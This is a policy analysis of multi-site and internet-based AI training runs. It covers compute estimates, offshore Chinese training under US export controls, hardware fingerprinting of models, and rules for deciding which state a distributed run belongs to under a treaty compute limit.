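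Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025. The largest data center held the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2 percent. Many chips sit idle at times, so a network could in principle gather more computing power from other sites than any single site has. Epoch AI considers this unrealistic on a large scale because a training project could get access to only a fraction of those chips. The largest sites are also growing quickly. Anthropic's New Carlisle site had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s at the time of that count and has since reached roughly 700,000, according to Epoch AI.

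Epoch AI concludes from the Folding@home and Bitcoin examples that internet networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It says this would leave room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But at the current rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8. Three and six years match a rate of fourfold a year, which is how fast internet runs were gaining on the frontier rather than how fast they were growing.

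Epoch AI puts the effective speed of Covenant AI's Templar network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center, but this figure may describe what the hardware could do in theory. The run's reported pace was far slower. With an average of 16.9 peers, each round used about 200 million tokens and lasted just over 21 minutes, which works out to about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that pace, the network was more than 4,000 times slower than the frontier data center and about 35 times slower than Folding@home at its peak.

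These corrections strengthen Epoch AI's main conclusion that internet projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Even its estimate of five and a half years from December 2025 runs to mid-2031. The ceilings would stop 20-fold growth well before then, and growth in 2026 fell far short of it. Companies with enough chips for a frontier run have little reason to use the public internet, because they can afford private fiber and efficient data centers.

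### What the compute bought

A model's usefulness doesn't fall in proportion to its size, even when it is a thousand times smaller. It helps to compare these models first with others trained with similar compute, and then with the best available.

On the first comparison, the internet-trained models do fairly well. Covenant-72B's base model was about level with K2, which LLM360 trained in one cluster with slightly more compute. The chat versions of the models had different strengths, as Lidin and colleagues found:

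| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style problems) | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 40.9 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |

Covenant-72B leads clearly on the first two tests and trails both models on the last two. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences between the base models mainly to data and training recipes, and the same probably applies here. In their small experiments on identical data, models trained with SparseLoCo scored higher than ordinarily trained ones on some of the benchmarks where Covenant-72B did well. So there is no sign that training over the internet ruined the model, although there is still no controlled test at 72 billion parameters. Of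 these models, only Consilience scored well below what would be expected for its compute.

The results are poor compared with the best models of their time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would get about 98. Two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Ratios between scores on the index don't measure relative capability, so these scores don't mean that Claude Fable 5.2 is less than twice as capable as INTELLECT-1.

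Much of this gap comes from work done after pre-training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pre-training loss, but their scores on Anthropic's own capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on that index, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite its better pre-training result. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods for training reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

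Covenant-72B's developers trained its chat version only on ordinary example conversations without step-by-step reasoning. Further training could therefore improve the model without another large pre-training run, and INTELLECT-2 showed that contributors can generate the rollouts for such training remotely. Projects that train over the internet can also adopt better algorithms as soon as someone publishes them. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects internet-trained models to stay closer to the frontier in ability than in compute.

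## How many borders the runs have crossed, and how this is known

The table sorts the known multi-site runs from least to most dispersed and ends with those whose chips nobody has publicly located.

| Run | Location of the chips | Who disclosed it | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Several data centers, possibly on one campus | Google | Number of sites, distances, countries |
| GPT-4.5 | Several clusters | OpenAI's chief system architect | Whether the clusters were at different sites, countries |
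| Gemini 1.5 | Several data centers | Google, cited by Kryś and colleagues | Distances, countries |
| Gemini Ultra | Several sites | The head of Google Cloud, to DCD | Number of sites, distances, countries |
| Nvidia's speed test | Chicago and Ashburn, US | Nvidia | Nothing at country level |
| Orion-100B | Five data centers in the US | Macrocosmos | Nothing at country level |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter run | Four US regions | Douillard | Nothing at country level |
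| OpenDiLoCo | Canada, Finland and two US states | Prime Intellect | Nothing at country level |
| Pluralis's experiment with Macs | Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto, plus one chip across an ocean | Miahi | Each country's share |
| INTELLECT-1 | Five countries on three continents | Prime Intellect | The text names only the US; each country's share |
| INTELLECT-2 | Rollouts from America, Australia and Northern Europe | A public dashboard, as Clark described it | Site of the training cluster, exact countries, shares |
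| Consilience | "Worldwide" | Nous Research | Countries |
| Pluralis-8B | Shown on a dashboard during the run | Pluralis | Countries |
| Covenant-72B | Probably several countries | Nobody | Countries |
| Teutonic-I | Unlocated | Nobody | Countries |

Developers have said the least about where the largest runs took place. Prime Intellect named every location used in OpenDiLoCo, a test on 32 chips, but Google and OpenAI haven't named a country for any of the four runs at the top of the table.

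Four of the runs certainly crossed a border: OpenDiLoCo, the experiment with Macs, INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2. INTELLECT-1 is the largest of these with a published size, and it used hundreds of times less compute than Gemini Ultra. Covenant-72B was eight times larger than INTELLECT-1 and would replace it as the largest if its peers were in more than one country. They probably were, but Covenant AI hasn't said so.

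There is no public evidence that any of the frontier runs in the table used chips in two countries at once, but this doesn't prove that they all stayed in one country. Google has data centers on several continents, and nothing it has published rules out a Gemini run that included one outside the US. The evidence against such a run is indirect. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini 2.5 was trained at a campus in Ohio. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, suggested that Google could link its Ohio sites with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train a single model, which would also keep the run inside the US. Google's long-distance test used only US regions, although Douillard presents the method as a way to train across "globally distributed data centers".

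The table has no run on Europe's public supercomputers and no Chinese multi-site test, but that doesn't mean that none took place. A cross-border run is plausible in Europe because its largest public machines are in different countries, including LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. However, a project with computing time on both LUMI and Leonardo might train a separate model on each, which would count as two domestic runs. A Chinese test between, say, Beijing and Inner Mongolia could show that long-distance training works, but it would not cross a national border.

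### Offshore runs

A large run can also involve two countries without being split between them. US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese developers rent them elsewhere. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Techzine's summary of the story describes a steady increase in training abroad since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. TechSpot names Singapore and Malaysia among the locations.

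Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote the following May that both companies seemed to have relied mainly on Southeast Asian data centers for their most advanced models. They think Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but prefer other countries because US authorities can gather intelligence more easily at home.

Nobody has published a count of these runs, and the figures for rented capacity are rough. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that China rents 23 percent of its computing power abroad in 2026. Two-thirds of that demand goes to Southeast Asia, which would be about 15 percent of China's total. She also estimates that 32 percent of the working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants,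 or up to 63 percent if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Some of this capacity serves users instead of training models, so its size is only a loose upper limit on offshore training.

The most specific allegation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Kratsios, the White House official, wrote on July 22 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The word "likely" suggests that he was inferring what the chips were for. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. On July 23, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China opposed turning technology and trade into political issues. His reply, as reported in the Caijing article on 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), doesn't address whether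 Moonshot used chips in Thailand.

If he is right, this run was far larger than any known for certain to have crossed a border. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic study from November 2026, estimates that Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300) for two to three months. In 75 days, 2,500 such chips would perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if each ran at 35 percent of its peak speed of about 2.5 quadrillion operations per second. That is nearly 30 times the compute of Covenant-72B. ByteDance could carry out an even larger run. The study cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into Malaysian data centers for the company's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion.

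Kratsios's post is also consistent with a cross-border run. He mentions servers that Moonshot acquired and others it accessed in Thailand, but he does not say where the acquired servers are or link both groups to one model. A Chinese developer with one cluster at home and another in Southeast Asia could split a run between them and would have little reason to announce it. There is no public evidence that Moonshot or anyone else has split a run this way.

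US officials and reporters have said that other Chinese developers' chips are in China. In early 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips. According to Deccan Herald, the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, according to The Decoder.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on financing documents for 32 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. Moonshot's reported rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg put at roughly 350 percent above the US rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. Even if the documents are genuine, these servers can't account for Kimi K3. At the usual eight chips per server, they hold 256 chips, a tenth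 of the estimated requirement, and Moonshot reportedly signed the deal in August, after the model's release.

The price shows why companies go abroad, but going abroad is becoming harder. According to the Caijing article, US rules in August 2026 mostly didn't forbid Chinese companies from renting chips in Southeast Asia, because the rules regulated the movement of goods. Companies that were on US sanctions lists or hid who controlled them could still break the law by renting. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that in early November, Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more chips before Washington tightened the rules.

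The new US rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of its numbers in bits. An H100 counts for 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license to continue. By December 1, Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens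 Supply*.

### Why the largest runs appear to stay in one country

The capacity of undersea cables limits training across continents less than it first seems to. The transatlantic cable MAREA carries about 200 terabits per second. A company using a twentieth of that could exchange the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in 1.6 seconds. In synchronous training, the exchange would noticeably lengthen a step of several seconds unless the chips kept computing during it. If the workers exchanged results only every 100 steps, it would add an average of 0.016 seconds per step. Google's test across four US regions used connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at most 1/40,000 of MAREA's capacity.

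Cable capacity would still matter for the largest models planned on paper. The 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design has a gradient of 1.15 petabits, which would take 115 seconds to send over the same twentieth of the cable. A hundred training steps take 480 seconds in that design, so exchanging gradients once every hundred steps would make the run 24 percent longer if the chips waited for each exchange. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would reduce this to 6 percent. Many borders can also be crossed without an undersea cable.

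A more important reason is that the largest campuses are still big enough for a frontier run. OpenAI's site in Abilene has the equivalent of just over 1 million H100s. If they did nothing else and ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take about a month to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. A company with a campus like that has little to gain from adding a second site, at home or abroad. If it needs more power, it can start with its other domestic sites, where it already has staff and fiber.

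Extending a training run to another country can raise some costs and lower others. Fiber accounts for well under 1 percent of the total cost of Epoch AI's design, so the price of a longer cable wouldn't determine whether a run crosses a border. A foreign site involves another set of permits, taxes and contracts, but it may have cheaper electricity or a quicker grid connection. Companies do build data centers abroad for those reasons, though these can train separate models or serve customers without being part of a cross-border run.

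Export controls affect American and Chinese companies differently. The November rule extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts qualifying US-headquartered companies, so American developers remain largely free to put chips there. For Chinese developers, the controls have been a reason to move whole runs abroad, since the best chips are hard to get at home. Splitting a run among several foreign data centers, each below the threshold, wouldn't avoid the new rule. Morrison Foerster explain that it adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", facilities whose network connections let them share resources and balance work as a unit. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

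Security is harder to weigh. With data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so training in a second country could give another government and another set of employees physical access to all the parameters. Companies already take some of this risk when they serve finished models from data centers abroad, but an unreleased model may be more sensitive, because its developer has had less time to test it and competitors don't yet know what it can do. US law has become less of an obstacle to keeping parameters abroad. The Biden administration introduced an export control category for them in January 2025, the Trump administration said that May that it wouldn't enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

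Synchronizing rarely therefore solves a problem that rich companies could already mostly solve by paying for fiber. It doesn't address licenses, theft or the convenience of a single campus. This could change if spare electricity became much easier to find in a neighboring country than at home.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The evidence about location is uneven. The table runs roughly from the most to the least direct.

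| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | INTELLECT-1's report | How many sites or countries a run used | Anything the developer prefers to omit |
| Company statement | Google Cloud's head on Gemini Ultra | That more than one site took part | Distances and countries |
| Dashboard or blockchain | The dashboard for INTELLECT-2 | Which accounts contributed, and sometimes roughly from where | Who owned the chips, and their exact location |
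| Press report | The Financial Times on Alibaba and ByteDance | Which companies rent chips in which countries | Which model they trained, and whether all of it |
| Government allegation | Kratsios on Moonshot | That officials believe a company used certain chips | The evidence behind it |
| Outside inference | Satellite images, traces in a model's parameters | Where large sites are, or what type of chip started a run | What ran at a site, or where the chip was |

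A technical report is the best source only if the developer discusses location in it, and many developers say little even about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information about the training hardware for at least 40 percent of leading models.

Bittensor's blockchain is a permanent public record of which accounts contributed to Covenant-72B, but not of their countries. A dashboard that estimates locations from internet addresses is more useful, although contributors can hide their addresses or rent a machine far from where they are.

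Commercial records can mislead too. The Caijing article reports that sales billed to Singapore make up around 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but that over 99 percent of that hardware went elsewhere, according to Nvidia's filings. The Qingyang documents are more specific, naming a city, a type of chip and a price, but they no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked about them. Even a genuine lease shows only that a company could use the chips, and it might have used them to serve customers rather than to train a model.

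Satellite images have a similar limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* combines them with building permits to estimate when a site opens and how much power and computing capacity it has. This works well for counting the sites that could host a frontier run, but the images don't show whether a site's chips are training a model alone, sharing the work with chips in another country, or answering users' questions.

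Unemployment Labs found a way to get some information about a model's training hardware from the model itself. Before training starts, software fills the parameters with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. The pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and faint traces of it survive training. Will DePue, who wrote the study, searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced these traces. He found matches to Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. The strongest evidence for each of the six was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations, while chance alone would produce a best match of about 8. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

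Two of the six models are versions of DeepSeek V4, from April 2026. The US official who spoke to Reuters had expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before release, but both versions still contain some.

For Kimi K3, the method points to a GB200 or GB300. This fits what Kratsios said about the type of chip, but the method can't distinguish a GB300 in Thailand from one in China. It also identifies only the chips on which a developer started the model. Most of the parameters in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code come from the older Hopper generation, but a small part matches a B200 or B300, so different stages of one model's training can use different hardware, and perhaps different sites.

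For other models, the result is compatible with both domestic and offshore training. Alibaba's newest models with public parameters appear to have been trained on Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. That generation includes the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the H100, which it couldn't sell there. The two chips leave identical traces, so Alibaba could have trained these models on H800s in China or on H100s in Malaysia.

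None of these methods would reveal a secret cross-border run. An investigator would need evidence that two sites were working on the same model, most likely from the traffic between them. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, but warn that this will be difficult unless cloud companies share information. Transfers can also be infrequent. INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for 38 minutes between exchanges, and a developer hiding a run could delay or disguise the transfers.

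## Which state a run would belong to

An investigator who had located every chip in a run would still need a rule for deciding which state answers for it. Negotiators could choose from at least four:

1. *Location rule*: each state answers for the computing that chips on its territory perform.
2. *Developer rule*: the developer's home state answers for the whole run.
3. *Direction rule*: the state from which people direct the run answers for all of it, wherever the company has its headquarters.
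4. *Every-host rule*: each state that has any of the chips answers for the whole run.

### A run split among three states

Suppose a treaty forbids any run above 10²⁶ FLOP and a company carries out one of 2 × 10²⁶. State A hosts 45 percent of the computing, state B 30 percent and state C 25 percent. The company is headquartered in A, but the engineers directing the run work in B. The table shows how much computing each rule would attribute to each state, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

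| Rule | State A | State B | State C | Sum | States over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | None |
| Developer | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | A |
| Direction | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | B |
| Every host | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | All three |

Under the location rule, no state exceeds the limit even though the run is twice that size. If L is the limit and s is the largest share that any one state hosts, a developer can carry out a run of up to L/s without putting any state over the limit. With a largest share of 45 percent, the maximum is 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten states with equal shares could host a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra.

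A treaty can close this gap by first comparing the whole run with the limit, then using location only to decide which governments have to act. But no state could add up the run's total from its own records, so all three would have to report their figures to each other or to a common body.

The developer rule requires no sum across states, but it does require a definition of the developer's home state. If that is where the company is registered, it could set up a subsidiary in a state outside the treaty and have it rent the chips. The US export rule of November 2026 uses the location of a company's headquarters, which is harder to move than a registration. The direction rule instead uses the location of the people who start the run, change its settings and can stop it, but a team can work from several countries at once, and its members can log in from anywhere.

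The every-host rule counts the run three times. This does no harm under a ban on individual runs, since it gives three governments a reason to stop the same run. But it would distort a treaty that also gave each state a yearly allowance. If the allowance were 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, state C would use up half of it on a run for which it had hosted only 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A state that hosted a single machine would also use up half its allowance, so governments might keep their researchers out of international projects. Counting the run only against states that hosted at least 1 percent of it would spare such states, and a developer could keep every state below that minimum only by spreading the run across more than 100 of them.

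Space law has a version of the every-host rule. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state counts as a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. States that launch an object jointly are each liable for all the damage it causes.

### How the rules treat actual runs

| Run | Location | Developer | Direction | Every host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
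| Gemini Ultra | Unpublished, possibly only the US | US | US or UK | Same states as by location |
| INTELLECT-1 | Five countries, shares unpublished | US | Probably US | Five countries, 6 × 10²² FLOP each |
| INTELLECT-2 | Several countries if rollouts count as training, otherwise the training cluster's country | US for the last stage, China for the starting model | Probably US | Same states as by location |
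| Covenant-72B | Unknown | Covenant AI's home state, if it counts as the developer | The state where Covenant AI's staff worked | Unknown |
| An offshore run | Host state | Developer's home state | Usually the home state | Host state |

The rules assign a run to the same state when one company trains a model in its home country with staff who also work there. Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn was presumably such a case. Gemini Ultra would be another if all the sites Google used were in the United States, except that Google DeepMind, the division behind the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Under the direction rule, Britain might therefore be responsible for a run that used no chips in Britain.

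The developer rule clearly assigns INTELLECT-1 to the United States, because Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, wrote the code and made the decisions. The location rule would have worked badly even with a public list of sites. Under a treaty that required reports above 10²² FLOP, any country that hosted less than a sixth of the run would have had nothing to report. Host countries also could not have reported their final shares in advance, because machines joined during the run.

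INTELLECT-2 also involved an earlier developer, Alibaba, which had trained the starting model. If the treaty counts the two companies' work as one run, its rules must attribute that run to the American developer or the Chinese one, or divide the total between them. If it counts the work as two runs, developers in different states could build a large model in stages, each below the limit.

The location and every-host rules can't be applied to Covenant-72B because nobody has said where the chips were. The developer rule still works if the treaty lets the company that organizes a run count as its developer when outsiders own the chips. If a project had no coordinator, neither the developer rule nor the direction rule would identify anyone, but Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol had become fully decentralized. Teutonic, where miners took turns improving a model, is harder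 to assign because either a miner or the project could plausibly be the developer. Each miner trained alone and chose the data, while the project set the contest's rules.

An offshore run has no shares to divide, but the rules still disagree about which state it belongs to. The location and every-host rules assign it to the state where the chips are, while the developer and direction rules normally assign it to the state of the company renting them. If only one of the two states has joined the treaty, whether the limit applies depends on the rule. Under a pure developer rule, for example, a company from outside the treaty could rent chips inside it and train without limit.

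### What existing texts do

The EU looks at who puts a model on its market, regardless of where the chips are. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a model's *provider* under the AI Act is the company, person or public body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. A provider has the same duties wherever it is based, and one from outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there.

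If the company in the example sold its model in the EU, it would have to send the Commission one notification covering the whole 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross this threshold. It can know this before training begins, because it has to reserve its chips in advance.

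Under the guidelines, if several organizations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. By this reasoning, Prime Intellect would probably have been the provider of INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI the provider of Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-1 was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model, while Covenant-72B was trained with nearly five times that much.

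The European Commission counts nearly all compute that improves a model before release toward the systemic-risk threshold. When a developer averages or merges separately trained parameters, the compute used to train each set counts, so a developer couldn't treat each worker in a DiLoCo run as a separate small run. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, nor does compute used to train a larger model that the developer distills into a smaller one.

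A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Prime Intellect's budget for INTELLECT-2 allowed at most 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the company would be the provider only if the starting model took less than 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Training a 32-billion-parameter model takes that much compute after 2.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba almost certainly used more. By this test, INTELLECT-2 would still be Alibaba's model.

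California's law could produce the opposite result for a larger model of the same kind. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer later applies to "a preceding foundation model". A company that adds a little training to another company's huge model could therefore cross the threshold mostly because of the other company's compute. The definition doesn't mention where the chips are.

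The words "initiated the training" matter for pooled runs. If 20 contributors each supplied 10²⁵ FLOP to a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, none would have used enough computing power alone, but the organizer would have initiated a run intended to use all of it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify them. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

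Neither text divides a run among states or needs to, because a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento only needs to know whether its own law covers a company. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has to bind governments to each other, and it combines several of the rules. Article I obliges each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which covers host states as well as home states. Article IV, which contains the ban and the reporting duty, is narrower because it applies to those who "conduct" a run.

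In the example, the company in A clearly conducts the run. It is debatable whether a data center owner in B also conducts it by renting out chips. If the owner doesn't, B has no report to file under Article IV, although it would know more than A about what happened in the data centers on its territory. The draft requires a report to include, among other things, all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP, but it doesn't require a breakdown by site or country.

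The draft relies more on controlling chips than on attributing runs to states. It defines a *covered chip cluster* as a set of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, and requires each party to keep all such clusters under its jurisdiction in declared, monitored facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Each of the 14 machines in INTELLECT-1 had eight H100s, half the limit, but together they would have been a covered cluster spread over several jurisdictions. A Covenant-72B peer with eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, would have been over the limit on its own, so its host state would have had to register it.

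Two further provisions would make cross-border runs rare. Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present "at the training facility", which implies a single site. INTELLECT-1 used up to eight data centers and would presumably have needed inspectors at all of them. Article VIII also restricts research on distributed training that could allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities. The draft therefore focuses more on preventing dispersed runs than on assigning them to states, which is reasonable for a treaty that aims to halt progress. A treaty that permitted large runs would need more detailed rules about who is responsible for them.

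Its definitions also treat pre-training and post-training as separate runs. The ceiling for post-training is 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the general ceiling. The definitions do not specify whether several rounds of post-training on the same model add up. If each round counts separately, a developer could move the model from state to state and use just under 10²³ FLOP in each.

### Private companies and state responsibility

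A treaty has to spell this out because international law doesn't automatically treat what a private company does as an act of its government. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. (Lawyers use "attributable" in a narrow sense here, to mean that the conduct counts as the state's own.)

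Conduct by a ministry, an army or another state organ always counts as an act of that state. So does conduct by a body that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, as long as it acts in that role. If a defense ministry trained a model on rented chips abroad, the run would be its own state's act. A private developer's run becomes a state's act only in special circumstances, mainly when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

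Money and general support are not enough to make a group's actions the state's own. The Commission cites the International Court of Justice's case about the contras, the rebels whom the United States backed in Nicaragua. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. So a government that subsidizes a developer or sells it cheap electricity would not normally make the developer's runs its own. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control", though the Commission notes that the tribunal was deciding a different kind of question.

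Treaties usually address private conduct by requiring states to prevent it. Under an earlier draft article in the United Nations records, a private person's conduct is not an act of the state, but the state can be responsible if its organs should have prevented or punished that conduct and failed to. Article IV of the draft AI treaty takes this approach by obliging a party "to not permit" forbidden runs.

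Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state that has promised to prevent an event breaks its promise when the event occurs, and remains in breach for as long as the event continues. If the run in the example lasts 100 days at a steady pace, it passes the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on day 50. By then A has hosted 0.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP, B 0.3 × 10²⁶ and C 0.25 × 10²⁶. If each state had promised to prevent its territory from contributing to a run whose total exceeded the limit, all three would be in breach from that day until the run stopped. None would be in breach at any point if each had promised only to keep its own share below the limit.

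General law does not add together the shares of A, B and C. The Commission's rule on *composite acts* covers acts that are individually harmless but wrongful as a series. Once the series is long enough to be wrongful, the breach extends back to its first act. This could apply to a government that conducted ten small runs as parts of a large one, if the treaty defined the breach by their total. But the rule covers only a series of acts by one state. Another article makes a state responsible for knowingly helping a second state commit a wrongful act, if the act would also be wrongful for the helper. It would apply to B and C if A's government were behind the run and both hosts knew what the chips were being used for. For a private run, a complaining government would first have to show that A had broken a duty of its own.

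### Whether governments could find the run

The choice of rule matters little if a government doesn't know about a run. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments could still keep track of the largest runs. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told the site that fears of losing track of these runs are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, even one spread across many sites, and governments can follow those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and could share that information to catch a customer who splits a run among several providers. A secret network of sites would also require construction that is hard to hide, including laying a great deal of fiber.

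Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion because it expects projects that train over the internet to stay far behind the frontier this decade. As long as only a handful of very large companies can afford frontier runs, whether in a few huge data centers or in several joined by dedicated links, governments can regulate those runs fairly easily.

Kryś and colleagues agree that the largest cloud companies will probably stay ahead, and that controls on chips remain useful. They worry more about what they call *compute structuring*, in which a developer evades a threshold by splitting one run into smaller workloads at different cloud companies. Training methods that rarely synchronize make this much more feasible, although the researchers don't know how likely anyone is to try it. They find that work on the necessary safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, is progressing too slowly. They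 also warn that in a truly decentralized network, there might be nobody whom a government could order to stop.

These positions are closer than they look, because Heim and Pilz describe information sharing among cloud companies as something governments could set up, while Kryś and colleagues warn about what happens without it. The newer evidence on fiber favors Kryś and colleagues. Google's run across four US regions needed no new fiber, so a developer that accepts rare synchronization may not have to lay any either. The argument from chip purchases has held up better, because synchronizing less often doesn't reduce the chip-hours needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and may increase them.

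Much of the remaining disagreement depends on where a treaty sets its limit. An internet project would have to be more than 200 times larger than Covenant-72B to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, so Epoch AI and Heim and Pilz seem to be right for now. To exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to be only about twice as large, and renting the machines would cost around $5 million at Covenant-72B's prices. INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B, Consilience and Covenant-72B would all have needed approval under the draft treaty. Epoch AI points out that if enforcement depends on large data centers, internet projects put a lower bound on the size of models that governments can regulate.

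Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and sites with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest unregistered group their draft allows, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But 25 such groups working together would need only a month. The draft forbids owners from linking groups for this purpose, but inspectors would have to find the groups to enforce that rule.

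Transformer gives reinforcement learning as the main reason its conclusion might not last, because generating rollouts doesn't require huge sites or much fiber. A developer could run the updates in one visible cluster and generate the rollouts in many small rented ones. Being able to trace a run would still settle only part of the question, because a list of a dozen companies is enough for the developer rule but doesn't show how much of a company's run took place in each country.

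### The records that would settle the shares

To divide a run by location, an investigator needs the compute performed at each site. The European Commission's guidelines have a formula for estimating compute from hardware that also works for one site at a time:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the fraction of that speed they achieve. A state's share is the sum for its sites divided by the sum for all sites. If the run in the example took 100 days on H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, A would have hosted about 26,300 chips, B 17,600 and C 14,600.

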